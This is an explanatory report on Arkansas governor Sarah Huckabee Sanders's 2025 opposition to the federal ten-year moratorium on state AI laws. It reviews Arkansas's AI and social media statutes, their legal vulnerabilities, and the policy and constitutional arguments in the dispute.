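# Sarah Huckabee Sanders and the 2025 fight over a federal moratorium on state AI laws

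## Sanders's career and her record on technology before the AI dispute

In June 2025, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas and President Donald Trump's former press secretary, led a group of 17 Republican governors who asked Congress to drop a clause from Trump's main bill of the year, a tax and spending package called the One Big Beautiful Bill. The clause would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence (AI) for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause on July 1, 2025.

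Congress and the state legislatures often pass laws on the same subject. When a federal law conflicts with a state law, the federal law overrides it under the Constitution, which is called federal preemption. Congress can also preempt state laws deliberately, by passing a statute that bars states from regulating something, and it often sets a national standard at the same time. The AI clause set no national standard. It was a moratorium that would have let states keep their AI laws on the books but barred them from enforcing those laws for ten years.

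Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes in practice, because it takes 60 to end debate. Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority, provided its contents are budgetary. Republicans held 53 seats in 2025, so they could pass Trump's bill without any Democratic votes. But a ban on enforcing state AI laws is not obviously a budget matter, so the moratorium fit awkwardly in the bill from the start. A few Republican senators could also sink a clause by opposing it, and a Republican governor was better placed than any Democrat to turn them against it.

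### Career

Few governors had closer ties to Trump than Sanders. She advised his 2016 campaign, joined the White House as deputy press secretary in January 2017, and served as press secretary from July 2017 to July 2019. When she announced in January 2021 that she would run for governor, Trump endorsed her the next day. She won in November 2022 with 62.96% of the vote and took office on January 10, 2023, becoming the first woman to govern Arkansas. Her father, Mike Huckabee, was governor from 1996 to 2007 and is now Trump's ambassador to Israel.

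She had also worked on the Senate campaigns of both senators who would vote on the moratorium for Arkansas. She managed John Boozman's in 2010 and was a senior adviser to Tom Cotton's in 2014.

Sanders does not seem to have lost Trump's support over the AI dispute. He endorsed her for a second term in November 2025, four months after the Senate vote. On November 3, 2026, she defeated Fred Love, a Democratic state senator from the Little Rock area, as the Associated Press reported in *Republican Sarah Huckabee Sanders wins reelection for governor in Arkansas* (2026). She won comfortably with 53.82% of the vote, though her share was about nine points lower than in 2022. Love received 38.63% and the Libertarian Colt Shelby 7.55%.

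### The Social Media Safety Act and what followed

Sanders made her first big attempt to regulate technology companies in the spring of 2023, within months of her inauguration, when she signed Act 689, the Social Media Safety Act. The law was meant to keep minors off social media unless a parent agreed. *NetChoice, LLC v. Tim Griffin* (2025), the ruling by the US District Court for the Western District of Arkansas that struck it down, gives a good short account of how it worked.

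The Act required anyone in Arkansas, adult or minor, to prove their age before opening an account on a covered platform. The platform had to hire an outside vendor to check a government-issued ID or use another "commercially reasonable" method, such as software that estimates age from a face or a voice. Adults who passed could open an account, but minors had to wait until the platform had confirmed a parent's express consent. The Act did not specify how to establish who the parent was or whether the consent was real.

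The Act defined a social media company as one whose users could set up a public profile mainly to socialize, post material, see other people's posts, and connect with them by request and acceptance. It exempted career sites and sites devoted entirely to gaming. It also exempted sites where users simply subscribe to someone's content, unless those sites let people make short videos of "dancing, voice-overs, or other acts of entertainment". Another exemption covered companies that sold cloud storage, business security software or certain school products and earned less than a quarter of their revenue from social media, which exempted Google and therefore YouTube. The Act also exempted platforms of businesses with under $100 million a year in revenue, among them Parler, Gab and Trump's Truth Social.

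NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and X, sued the state's attorney general, Tim Griffin, who would have had to enforce the law. The court temporarily blocked the Act before it could take effect on September 1, 2023. The US District Court for the Northern District of California (2024), in a later case about a similar California law, dated the block to August 31. On March 31, 2025, Judge Timothy L. Brooks made the block permanent. He ruled that the Act violated the First Amendment's protection of speech, which includes the freedom to read and hear it, and was too vague to satisfy the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process.

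The state had evidence that children come to harm online. The US District Court for the Western District of Arkansas cited figures from a 2023 report by the US Surgeon General. Up to 95% of people aged 13 to 17 used social media, and adolescents who spent more than three hours a day on it faced double the risk of poor mental health. Eighth and tenth graders averaged three and a half hours a day. These figures show an association, but not whether heavy use causes teenagers' unhappiness or results from it. The state also relied on FBI warnings about sextortion, in which adults pose as girls online to trap teenage boys. Some victims were as young as ten.

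Brooks accepted much of this. He wrote that "unfettered social media access can and does harm minors", a line that Eric Goldman, a law professor, thought too generous to the state (*Arkansas' Social Media Safety Act Permanently Enjoined*, 2025). Goldman opposes age-check mandates on principle, but his summary of the reasoning is useful. Deciding whether the Act covered a website required looking at what people posted there, which made it a content-based restriction. The Act also favored film studios and established media over amateurs. Courts apply their hardest test, strict scrutiny, to such laws. The state must have a compelling interest, and the law must fit that interest closely.

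The Act's exemptions kept it from being narrowly tailored, as strict scrutiny requires. A legislature can normally address a problem one piece at a time, but under this standard the pieces it leaves out count against it. Arkansas had cited how many reports of suspected child exploitation each service files. As Goldman recounts, the Act covered some services that file few reports and exempted others that file many. It also left out many leading private messaging services, although the state had complained about the psychological effects of private messaging. The Act required a parent's consent only when the account was opened and did not govern what the child saw afterwards. The judge called the age check "maximally burdensome".

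Arkansas argued that the parental controls already built into phones, routers, browsers and apps were not enough. Its expert told the court that many parents do not know these tools exist, cannot use them, or have children who get around them. That seems right, but it is less convincing as an argument for the Act, because the state could have taught parents about the tools before it asked every adult for an ID.

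The court found the Act vague because its coverage depended on terms such as "primary purpose" and "substantial function". When the case ended, it was still unclear whether the Act covered Snapchat, Nextdoor or Pinterest.

Sanders and the legislature tried again almost immediately. In April 2025 she signed Act 900, which rewrote the 2023 law, and Act 901, which lets parents sue platforms over certain harms to their children. NetChoice sued over the new laws in June, the same month as the governors' letter on AI. Sanders therefore entered the moratorium fight having just lost one First Amendment case and with another on the way. The First Amendment would continue to limit what Arkansas could do to technology companies whether or not Congress passed the moratorium.

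Her limits on phones in schools are easier to defend in court. Act 122 of 2025, the Bell to Bell, No Cell Act, requires public school districts to keep students off their phones during the school day. The state can set rules for its own classrooms without restricting whom private companies may serve or requiring adults to show identification.

### The AI and Analytics Center of Excellence

Sanders has been keen on AI in her own government, though the social media laws make her look like a plain opponent of the technology industry. "Arkansas' state government can't get caught flat-footed," she said when she launched a working group on AI, the AI and Analytics Center of Excellence, on June 26, 2024 (the date is from MySaline (2024), a local news site).

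The center was a committee, and creating it did not take an executive order. According to the Arkansas Governor's Office's *Governor Sanders Launches AI Working Group* (2024), the Data and Transparency Panel, an existing body that oversees how state departments handle data, would set up the center as a subcommittee at its meeting the next day. Robert McGough, the state's chief data officer, would chair the center, which would meet monthly and last a year unless the governor extended or ended it.

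Officials had probably planned it for some time. *Establishment of the Arkansas AI and Analytics Center of Excellence* (2024), the founding memo from the Arkansas Department of Transformation and Shared Services, gives a deadline of December 15, 2023 for a first report, six months before the launch. The memo called for the center to write guidelines on eight matters, including bias, privacy, transparency, and intellectual property ownership. It also proposed three trial projects: detecting unemployment insurance fraud, reducing reoffending by former prisoners, and creating a state platform for job seekers. The governor's announcement included only the first two.

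Sanders publicly received the center's first report on February 7, 2025. She said in the Arkansas Department of Shared Administrative Services' *Governor Sanders Receives Report from Arkansas AI and Analytics Center of Excellence* (2025) that Arkansas had to protect its citizens from misuse of AI while weighing what the technology could do for government. Her office released the final report on February 13, 2026, according to the COSMOS Research Center's *Prof. Nitin Agarwal Featured in Arkansas Democrat-Gazette* (2026). Both halves are dated September 2025, so the report apparently went unpublished for five months.

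One half, the Arkansas AI & Analytics Center of Excellence's *AI in Arkansas Government Effectiveness* (2025), lists possible uses of AI in state government. Assistants would draft letters and summarize case files, other tools would look for underused state vehicles and unusual patterns in Medicaid claims, and a single website would guide residents through government forms. The list presents most of these as things AI "could" do.

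The case for AI in food aid is more concrete. Arkansas's payment error rate in SNAP, the federal food assistance program, was 9.56% in fiscal year 2024. From fiscal year 2028, states with a rate of 6% or more must pay between 5% and 15% of the cost of benefits. That rule comes from the One Big Beautiful Bill, which once included the moratorium, and it gave Arkansas a strong financial reason to use AI.

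The other half, the Arkansas AI & Analytics Center of Excellence's *AI in Arkansas Safety, Security, & Trust Report* (2025), deals with safeguards. It recommends a chief AI officer, a public inventory of every AI tool in use across departments, and training for all state employees. It also recommends judging each system against the risk management framework of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. An appendix contains a draft policy with its effective date left blank. Under the draft, departments would need approval from the Office of State Technology before acquiring an AI system. A person would have the final say in decisions that materially affect someone, such as those on benefits or enforcement. Employees who broke the rules could lose their jobs, and vendors could lose their contracts.

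These rules apply to the state's own agencies, staff and suppliers, and place no requirements on companies that sell AI to the public. They also rely heavily on federal guidance. The center urged Arkansas to align itself with Trump's AI Action Plan and with President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, even though Trump had revoked that order in January 2025, eight months before the date on the report. The center was looking for federal standards to follow, and nothing in its work suggests that Arkansas wanted a separate approach to AI for its own sake.

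The center's impact is harder to judge. Neither half of the final report gives results from the two trial projects, although testing AI in practice was supposed to set the center apart. The state has moved slowly toward appointing a chief AI officer. The center first proposed the post in its initial report, and the state was recruiting for it in 2026, as DeShong reported in *Arkansas Seeks Its First Chief AI Officer to Guide Strategy*. A state official told DeShong that the center had completed its work.

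The Arkansas AI & Analytics Center of Excellence's *Initial Report* (2025) made six recommendations. One of them, listed second, went beyond the government's own computers and advised the state to "enact legal protections against misuse of AI". The legislature was then a few weeks into its 2025 session, and four of the center's twenty members were legislators.

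## The AI laws Arkansas passed in 2025

The legislature was already working on the misuse of AI when the center recommended legal protections against it. In December 2024, Representative Scott Richardson had filed a bill on AI copies of people's faces and voices, and the House passed it eleven days before Sanders received the center's report. She signed the bill in February 2025 as Act 159. In April she signed Act 977, which extended the law on child sexual abuse material to images made with AI, and Act 927, which set rules on who owns the output of generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound or video). On the day the Senate removed the moratorium, she cited all three acts in the Arkansas Governor's Office's *Following Calls from Sanders, AI Regulatory Moratorium Removed*.

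Almost no legislators voted against these laws. Act 927 passed the House 94–0 and the Senate 33–0, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 1876* (2025), and Fred Love, Sanders's Democratic opponent in the 2026 election, voted for it. Act 159 passed the House 95–1, and the House later accepted a Senate amendment 92–0, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 1071* (2025). PRIA's *Arkansas HB1071* (2025) lists the Senate vote as 33–0. Act 977 passed the House 93–0 and the Senate 35–0, according to PRIA's *Arkansas HB1877* (2025). Richardson sponsored Acts 159 and 927, Representative Stephen Meeks sponsored Act 977 with 36 other House members, and Senator Joshua Bryant sponsored all three in the Senate. All three men are Republicans.

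The laws took effect on August 5, 2025, five weeks after the Senate vote. None of them set its own effective date or had an emergency clause, which would have brought it into force early. The state's attorney general calculated the August 5 date for all such acts of the 2025 session in *Opinion No. 2025-032* (Griffin, 2025). The law firm Orrick lists earlier dates for Acts 927 and 977 in its tracker of state AI laws, but nothing in either act supports them.

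### Act 159: faces and voices

Act 159 is short because most of the law it relies on already existed. The Arkansas General Assembly's *Frank Broyles Publicity Rights Protection Act of 2016* gave people a property right, known as a right of publicity, in the commercial use of their name, voice, signature, photograph and likeness. Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Arkansas*, a guide to the state's law, points out that a person does not have to be famous to have this right. The right passes to a person's heirs and lasts for fifty years after death. It binds individuals, companies, charities, schools and political parties.

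The Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1071* (2025), which became Act 159, added AI to two of the 2016 law's definitions and added a new definition. A "likeness" now includes an image generated with AI, and a "photograph" includes an AI-generated picture, video or three-dimensional model. Those two changes probably made little difference, because the 2016 law already covered reproductions of a person's image by practically any means.

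The new definition of "voice" matters more. The old law protected voices without defining them, so an advertiser could have argued that an imitation was not the person's voice. The new definition covers any sound readily identifiable as a particular person's, whether real or simulated.

If a car dealer in Little Rock clones a local radio host's voice for an advertisement without her permission, she can sue to stop the advertisement and recover both the fee she lost and the profits the dealer made from it. The dealer has not committed a crime under this law. The 2016 law exempts parody, news, books, films and most other creative work, unless the use is really an advertisement for something else. It also exempts use in connection with a political campaign, so a candidate who fakes an opponent's voice probably faces little legal risk under Act 159. Online services are exempt if they do not know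 that they are carrying unlawful material.

Act 159 applies only to commercial use, so the governor's office described it too broadly when it said the law protects Arkansans from "the nonconsensual use of their image and likeness in AI". People can still clone someone else's voice for private use, and companies that make voice-cloning software have no new duty to prevent it.

Publicity rights can also conflict with the First Amendment. Right of Publicity Roadmap cites a 2007 case in which the federal appeals court that covers Arkansas held that a fantasy sports business could use baseball players' names and statistics despite Missouri's right of publicity. The car dealer would have a much weaker First Amendment defense, because the fake advertisement implies an endorsement that the host never gave.

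### Act 977: child sexual abuse material

Act 977 makes it a crime to knowingly sell, distribute, possess or view the material it covers. Arkansas already banned sexually explicit images of children. Its computer crime law mentioned computer-generated images, but only as a kind of "reproduction", so a defendant could argue that a picture of a child who does not exist does not depict a child.

The Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1877* (2025) closed that gap by adding images that are "indistinguishable" from those of a real child. An image is indistinguishable if an ordinary person would conclude that it shows an actual child engaged in the conduct. Drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings do not count.

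Prosecutors can therefore charge someone who uses an image generator to make a photorealistic image of child sexual abuse and keeps it on a laptop, and they do not have to find a victim. Orrick notes that the penalties are mostly those already in the criminal code. The act restates that using a computer to facilitate the sexual abuse of a child is a Class B felony, which in Arkansas carries five to twenty years in prison.

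Despite the votes for the law, its constitutionality is not fully settled. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on realistic images made without any real child, partly because producing them harmed no child. Congress passed a narrower law the next year, and Arkansas's definition of "indistinguishable" closely follows the one in that law. A defendant whose images involved no real child could still raise a First Amendment defense, particularly if the images were not legally obscene. The state has a stronger case when someone uses AI to alter a photograph of an actual child.

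Act 977 exempts police investigations and online services that carry material posted by other people. It also has a more unusual exemption for red teaming, in which AI companies try to make their own models produce harmful output in order to find and fix weaknesses. A company that tests whether its image generator will produce abuse material could commit a serious crime if the generator produces any. The exemption protects online services that generate such material during good-faith testing, provided the testing takes place in a controlled environment and in collaboration with an AI developer.

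The exemption is sensible but narrow. It would probably cover the operator of an online image generator that tests its own system. A university researcher who downloaded a model and tested it alone would have a harder time qualifying, because she is not obviously an online service and is not working with a developer. The exemption is the only part of the three acts that deals with AI safety testing, which it allows but does not require.

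### Act 927: who owns what AI makes

Act 927 sets default rules for who owns AI-generated content and trained AI models. It contains no prohibitions and no civil or criminal penalties. Under the Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1876* (2025), the person who gives a generative AI tool its instructions owns the content it produces, as long as the content does not infringe someone else's copyright or other intellectual property. The person who provides the data or input used to train a model owns the trained model, as long as they acquired the data lawfully and have not signed their ownership away. If an employee does either of these things at the employer's direction and as part of the job, the employer owns the result.

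If a manager at a trucking company tells a clerk to train a model on the firm's invoices to catch billing errors, the company should own the model, because she trained it as part of her job and under the company's direction. She would own a model she trained at home, on her own initiative and with data she had lawfully acquired.

The drafting is loose even in this simple case. The employer rule gives the company the "model training data and generated content" but omits the trained model, which the rule for everyone else includes. A court would probably award the company the model anyway, since the invoices were the company's, but a law meant to settle ownership should not leave that question to a judge.

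It is also unclear what an owner can do with the right. *Mind the Gap* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that the act provides no specific rights or remedies. Courts might fall back on ordinary property claims, such as conversion (wrongly taking or keeping someone's property) or unjust enrichment.

The larger difficulty is that copyright is federal law, and the US Copyright Office registers only works with a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler challenged that rule by trying to register an image he said his AI system had made without human involvement. The office refused, and two courts upheld the refusal. *States Seek to Define Ownership of AI-generated Works* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to take the case in March 2026. A picture made entirely by AI therefore has no copyright owner, and copyright law does not stop anyone from copying it.

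Arkansas has given such a picture an owner, and Moreno (2026), in *States Eye AI Ownership Laws To Fill Federal IP Gaps*, called the rule the first of its kind. But the federal Copyright Act overrides state law when the work falls within the subject matter of copyright and the state right is equivalent to one that copyright grants. Mayer Brown expects that someone may challenge the Arkansas law on this ground and is unsure who would win. The firm thinks the law may survive if it covers only fully AI-generated works, since copyright excludes them.

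A serious objection to that argument comes from *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), in which a federal appeals court reasoned that a work can fall within the subject matter of copyright even if copyright does not protect it. Otherwise states could take back what Congress had left free for everyone to use. Arkansas could reply that the Copyright Act refers to "works of authorship", and that a picture with no human author is not one. PYMNTS treats that question as open after Thaler's case.

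The law's legal risk and usefulness depend on what ownership means. If it lets the owner stop strangers from copying a picture, it closely resembles copyright and is most at risk. If it only settles disputes between people who already deal with each other, such as an employer and an employee or a designer and a client, it is safer but adds less, because a contract can do the same job. It could still help small businesses that never wrote one. The 4As, a trade association for advertising agencies, welcomed the law partly for this reason, saying in *Arkansas Legislation Addresses AI-Generated Content Ownership and Publicity Rights* that it would make contracts clearer.

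Tim McFarlin, a law professor at Samford University, is more optimistic about the states' role. According to a university news item (Black, 2026), he notes that states granted patents and registered copyrights before the first federal laws of 1790, and suggests they could do so again for AI-generated works if federal law continues to exclude them. The precedent is limited because the states had no federal copyright statute to contend with in the 1780s.

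The law's scope could also shrink even if no court strikes it down. Mayer Brown points to *Allen v. Perlmutter*, a case about an image that a man produced by writing and refining hundreds of prompts. If the courts decide that this much effort makes someone an author, federal copyright will cover more AI-assisted work and Arkansas's rule will matter less. Other states have been slow to copy it. Iowa legislators introduced two similar bills in 2026, and neither got out of committee.

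### Other AI laws and what Arkansas left out

Sanders did not mention Act 827, although it may be the better example of protecting people from AI. She signed it on April 17, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill establishing criminal and civil penalties* (2025). The act makes it a crime to create or distribute sexually explicit or nude deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos) of a recognizable person without that person's consent. Victims can also sue, according to BillTrack50's *An Act Concerning Deepfake Visual Material of a Sexual Nature* (2025). Act 827 directly covers a high school student whose classmate makes a fake nude of her, while Act 159 would give her little help because the classmate is not selling anything. Act 827 passed 88–0 in the House and 35–0 in the Senate, as PRIA's *Arkansas HB1529* (2025) shows.

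The Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1958* (2025), which became Act 848, added AI to the technology and cybersecurity policies that public bodies must have. Meeks also sponsored this bill.

Most of this is ordinary state lawmaking. Arkansas extended its existing law on publicity rights, child abuse material and property to AI, mainly by regulating how people use the technology. None of the three acts Sanders cited requires the developer of an advanced model to test it for dangerous abilities, publish a safety plan or report accidents.

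California went much further in September 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Arkansas holds its regular legislative sessions in odd-numbered years, so the next one in which lawmakers could consider a similar law begins in January 2027.

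## Sanders's case against the moratorium, May and June 2025

A ten-year moratorium that began in July 2025 would have lasted through Arkansas's next five regular sessions. Its wording would have determined which state laws it blocked, and Republicans in Congress rewrote the wording several times before the Senate voted.

### What the moratorium said

The House passed its version on May 22, 2025, by 215 votes to 214. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, under *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025). The section gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with AI. It also barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce.

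The definitions were broad. An AI system was any tool that ran even partly on AI. An automated decision system was any process based on statistical modeling or data analytics, even without AI, that produced a score, classification or recommendation and so influenced or replaced a human decision. The Senate kept this definition. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, warned in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that it could stop states from overseeing insurance algorithms and utility rate models.

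The House text let states enforce any provision that carried a criminal penalty, an exemption Republicans added shortly before the vote. A committee spokesperson said the late changes mattered for enforcing laws on child sexual abuse material, according to *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

The text also set three tests for exempting other laws: whether a law helped companies deploy AI, whether it avoided imposing substantive requirements on AI that it did not impose on comparable technology, and whether it charged only reasonable fees. The drafters joined the tests with "and", so a court could have required a law to pass all three. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, treated them as separate exemptions. On their reading, a general ban on deceptive advertising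 would still have covered advertising made with AI. Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, was one of the moratorium's leading advocates.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, tied the ban to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD). Congress had created BEAD in 2021 with $42.45 billion to bring high-speed internet to places that lacked it. Awards ranged from $27 million for the US Virgin Islands to $3.3 billion for Texas, according to *Senate May Force States to Choose Between AI Oversight and Universal Broadband* (Weiner, 2025). Arkansas's share was just over $1 billion. The Commerce Department had committed the money to the states by the end of 2024, but they could not spend most of it without further federal approval.

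Cruz's first text, dated June 5, appears in full in Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025). It added $500 million to BEAD and let states spend BEAD money on AI infrastructure. States that enforced AI laws could not receive new BEAD money, and the Commerce Department could take back money it had already awarded them. The text also dropped the House's exemption for criminal laws.

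Cruz released a revised text on June 25 that called the ban a "temporary pause", though it still lasted ten years. He described it as voluntary because it applied only to states that wanted part of the new $500 million. Bullock and Arnold (2025) disagreed in *The AI Moratorium*, pointing out that the department could take back money from the full $42.45 billion, so a state that accepted a small new grant and later broke the pause could lose its whole award.

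Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025) reported that the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on whether a clause belongs in a budget bill, accepted the provision on June 27 on the condition that it affect only the new $500 million. Senate Republicans published another version the same day. *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), from the liberal Center for American Progress, said this version fixed most of the funding problem but still expressed doubts about one phrase.

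### The op-ed and the letter

That week, Sanders wrote in a *Washington Post* op-ed, *America Can't Wait 10 Years to Regulate AI*, that the Arkansas legislature had passed basic protections that the moratorium would stop for a decade. She asked senators to join Josh Hawley of Missouri and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, two Republicans who already opposed it. On June 27, she and 16 other governors sent a letter to the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the House speaker, Mike Johnson.

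The governors who signed (Republican governors, 2025) came from the South (Alabama, Arkansas, Georgia, Louisiana, Oklahoma, South Carolina and Tennessee), the Midwest (Iowa, Missouri, Nebraska, North Dakota and South Dakota) and the West (Alaska, Idaho, Montana, Utah and Wyoming). The governors of Texas and Florida, the two largest Republican-led states, did not sign. Some signatories had state AI laws to defend. Tennessee protects singers from AI copies of their voices, and Utah requires certain businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI.

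Sanders opened the op-ed by praising Trump's bill for cutting taxes, moving people off welfare and helping to secure the border, and the governors opened their letter in nearly the same words. Both she and the governors described the moratorium as a small provision "added by Congress" and did not blame Trump for it. This was good politics because it let Republican senators remove the clause without appearing to oppose the president. It was also generous to his administration, whose commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, publicly praised the bill for ending "the chaos of 50 different state laws".

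The governors had reason to complain that Congress was "burying" the provision without a proper debate. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, admitted she had voted for the House bill without knowing the moratorium was in it.

Sanders argued that states had written sensible rules for AI, that the moratorium would block them for ten years, and that Congress would not replace them. She said AI was changing too quickly for people to wait that long. She also argued that the founders had wanted states to have this kind of power, and that competition with China did not justify taking it away.

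She mostly had familiar harms in mind: sexual images of children, the use of people's likenesses without consent, and copyright disputes. She also expected AI to transform industries, jobs and "ways of life", but named no state law that dealt with this. Neither she nor the governors mentioned that people might lose control of advanced AI or use it to cause a catastrophe, for example by building a biological weapon. The moratorium would also have blocked most state laws on those dangers, so by opposing it she was in effect defending those laws, although she didn't argue for them.

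### Could Arkansas have enforced its laws?

Sanders wrote that Arkansas and other states "would be unable to ban AI child pornography" for ten years. She also told the conservative *Daily Signal* that "we simply cannot wait 10 years" to ban such material (Adams, *Sarah Sanders Joins Conservative Critics of AI Provision in GOP Budget Bill*, June 26, 2025). This was her most alarming claim but also her weakest, because Arkansas had already banned the material in April with Act 977. The moratorium instead raised the question of whether the state could enforce that act.

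Arkansas could still enforce Act 977 under the House text because the act is a criminal law. Even Cantwell (2025), in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, accepted that states could still prosecute people for spreading AI deepfakes.

Cruz's June 5 text gave Sanders a better argument because it had no exemption for criminal laws. Prosecutors could have argued that Act 977 punishes people for what they do with images and does not regulate AI systems. They could also have cited the text's exemption for "generally applicable" laws, since the act is part of a wider ban on child sexual abuse material. A defense lawyer would have responded that legislators wrote the act specifically to cover AI images. The state would probably have won, but the text made the dispute possible.

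Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee later maintained in *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* that its provision would not affect technology-neutral state laws, including those on child sexual abuse material, and would preserve laws on likeness. If Cruz was right about how the funding condition worked, Arkansas could also have avoided the pause by turning down the new money. That money totaled $500 million, an average of about $9 million for each of the 56 states and territories in BEAD. If his critics were right, Arkansas was risking more than $1 billion.

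Even without the state law, AI child pornography would have remained illegal under a similar federal ban, though more of the work would have fallen to federal prosecutors. The governors left the claim that it would become legal out of their letter, which is more persuasive as a result.

The moratorium threatened Arkansas's other laws to varying degrees. Act 159, on faces and voices, carries no criminal penalty, and Cantwell thought the moratorium might block similar laws in Tennessee, Illinois and Utah. Arkansas could have argued that its law treats a human impressionist and a voice-cloning program alike. Act 927, on ownership, deals specifically with AI, but a rule about who owns a picture may not "regulate" AI. Sanders could have emphasized Act 827, on sexual deepfakes, more than she did. Its criminal penalties would have survived the House text, but Cantwell expected the moratorium to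 stop victims from suing under such laws.

The governors' best example was Utah's rule that businesses must disclose their use of generative AI. The rule applies only to AI and is not a criminal law, so it was exactly the kind of rule the House text was written to block.

### Would Congress have filled the gap?

Sanders expected industry lobbying to paralyze Congress, and cited its "glacial movement" on protecting children from social media. Recent history supported her. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *Trump’s ‘big, beautiful’ bill could block states from regulating AI*, that lawmakers had introduced scores of AI bills but made little progress with most of them.

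The Take It Down Act was one important exception. Trump signed it three days before the House vote, and it requires platforms to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. Congress could therefore act when a harm was narrow and both parties wanted to stop it, but it was much less likely to agree on broader rules for AI companies, and the moratorium contained none.

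Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, took the opposite view from Sanders. He told a House hearing that state legislators felt "a creative ownership" over their own rules and had helped to prevent a federal privacy law. On this view, a moratorium would make a national agreement easier by removing the state laws that people wanted to protect. That is plausible for privacy, but a moratorium would also have immediately given AI companies most of what they wanted, leaving them with less reason to accept federal rules afterwards.

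Frazier and Thierer offered a precedent for removing state rules without replacing them. In 1998 Congress stopped states from imposing certain taxes on the internet, and the industry flourished. In reply, Tech Policy Press' *House Moratorium on State AI Laws Is Overbroad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional* pointed out that this moratorium initially lasted only three years. The tax moratorium also covered a much narrower subject. Congress made it permanent in 2016, which would not reassure anyone who feared that a "temporary" AI pause would last.

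Sanders's point about the speed of change can support either side. If nobody can predict what AI will do in ten years, a state law written today may soon be useless or harmful. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, gave measured support to "giving the country time" before regulating. But a legislature can amend a bad law at its next session. Under the moratorium, a state could not have enforced a new law against a harm that appeared in 2028. A pause of one or two years would have been much easier to defend on these grounds.

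### Fifty sets of rules and competition with China

The moratorium's supporters worried more about what larger states might do than about laws like Arkansas's. States had considered more than 1,000 AI bills in the first months of 2025. Frazier and Thierer wrote that if New York and Illinois both passed their pending AI safety bills, developers would have to write separate reports for each state and undergo regular outside audits, and small companies would struggle to pay for them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told senators that a patchwork of rules would be "quite burdensome".

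Cruz argued that a patchwork of state AI laws would drive AI development abroad and cause the United States to "lose the AI race to China". Obernolte called it the fastest way to secure Chinese dominance. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator from North Carolina, told The Dispatch that in China "they're not doing this on a province level" (*GOP Lawmakers Wage Tug-of-War Over AI Regulation*, 2025).

Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, supported suspending state AI laws for several years while Congress wrote a national one, according to AEI, a conservative think tank. He did so even though he had signed a demanding state law that requires companies to take reasonable care that AI does not discriminate in important decisions.

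Most bills fail, so counting bills made the problem look larger than it was. Tuquero (2025), a reporter at the fact-checking site PolitiFact, cited a count of at least 75 measures that 28 states had adopted or enacted by June. Most of the enacted laws dealt with particular uses of AI in areas such as health care, government, elections and crime. These laws can still be a nuisance for companies, but few of them specify how developers must build models.

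The comparison with China is also weaker than Tillis suggested. China has had national rules for generative AI since 2023, including security assessments for some services. Its example shows that a country can compete while regulating AI nationally, which is an argument for a federal standard. The moratorium did not include one, though Altman had asked for "one federal framework".

Sanders did not dispute that the race with China mattered. She pointed out that Arkansas had been the first state to force a Chinese-affiliated company off its farmland, which made it hard to accuse her of being soft on Beijing. She argued that Americans should not have to sacrifice their "health, safety and prosperity" to win. This principle is reasonable, but it does not establish how much the country can regulate AI without falling behind. It is enough to defend Arkansas's own laws because they cost AI developers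 almost nothing. A strict audit law in New York would need a separate defense, which Sanders did not offer.

### The founders and the "laboratories of democracy"

Sanders called the moratorium "the antithesis of what our founders envisioned". Her argument mixes up whether Congress may override state laws with whether it should. The founders left states broad authority over health, safety and crime, but they also gave Congress power over interstate commerce, partly because states had been obstructing one another's trade. National Law Review cites a letter in which James Madison complained about this obstruction. AI services cross state lines constantly, so Congress can clearly regulate them and override state laws that conflict with its rules.

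The harder constitutional issue was whether Congress could block state laws without regulating anyone itself. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting. The Court held that Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state legislatures. Just Security's *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium* (2025) argued that the House text probably broke this rule because it gave orders to states without regulating private companies.

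Riggs, a law student at Yale, made the better argument in *Moratoria After Murphy*. The Airline Deregulation Act is also worded as a prohibition on states, and the Court in *Murphy* accepted it because it gives airlines a right to be free of certain state laws. An AI moratorium would have given AI companies a similar right. Riggs still thought that overriding state laws without a federal standard was a bad idea. No court ruled on whether Congress could impose the moratorium, but Sanders's case did not depend on the answer, because she was asking Congress not to use a power it probably had.

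In her policy argument, Sanders wrote that states should be "laboratories of democracy". The idea comes from Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a state could try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". Other states can copy what works and avoid what fails. This suits AI, which is so new that nobody has much experience of which rules work.

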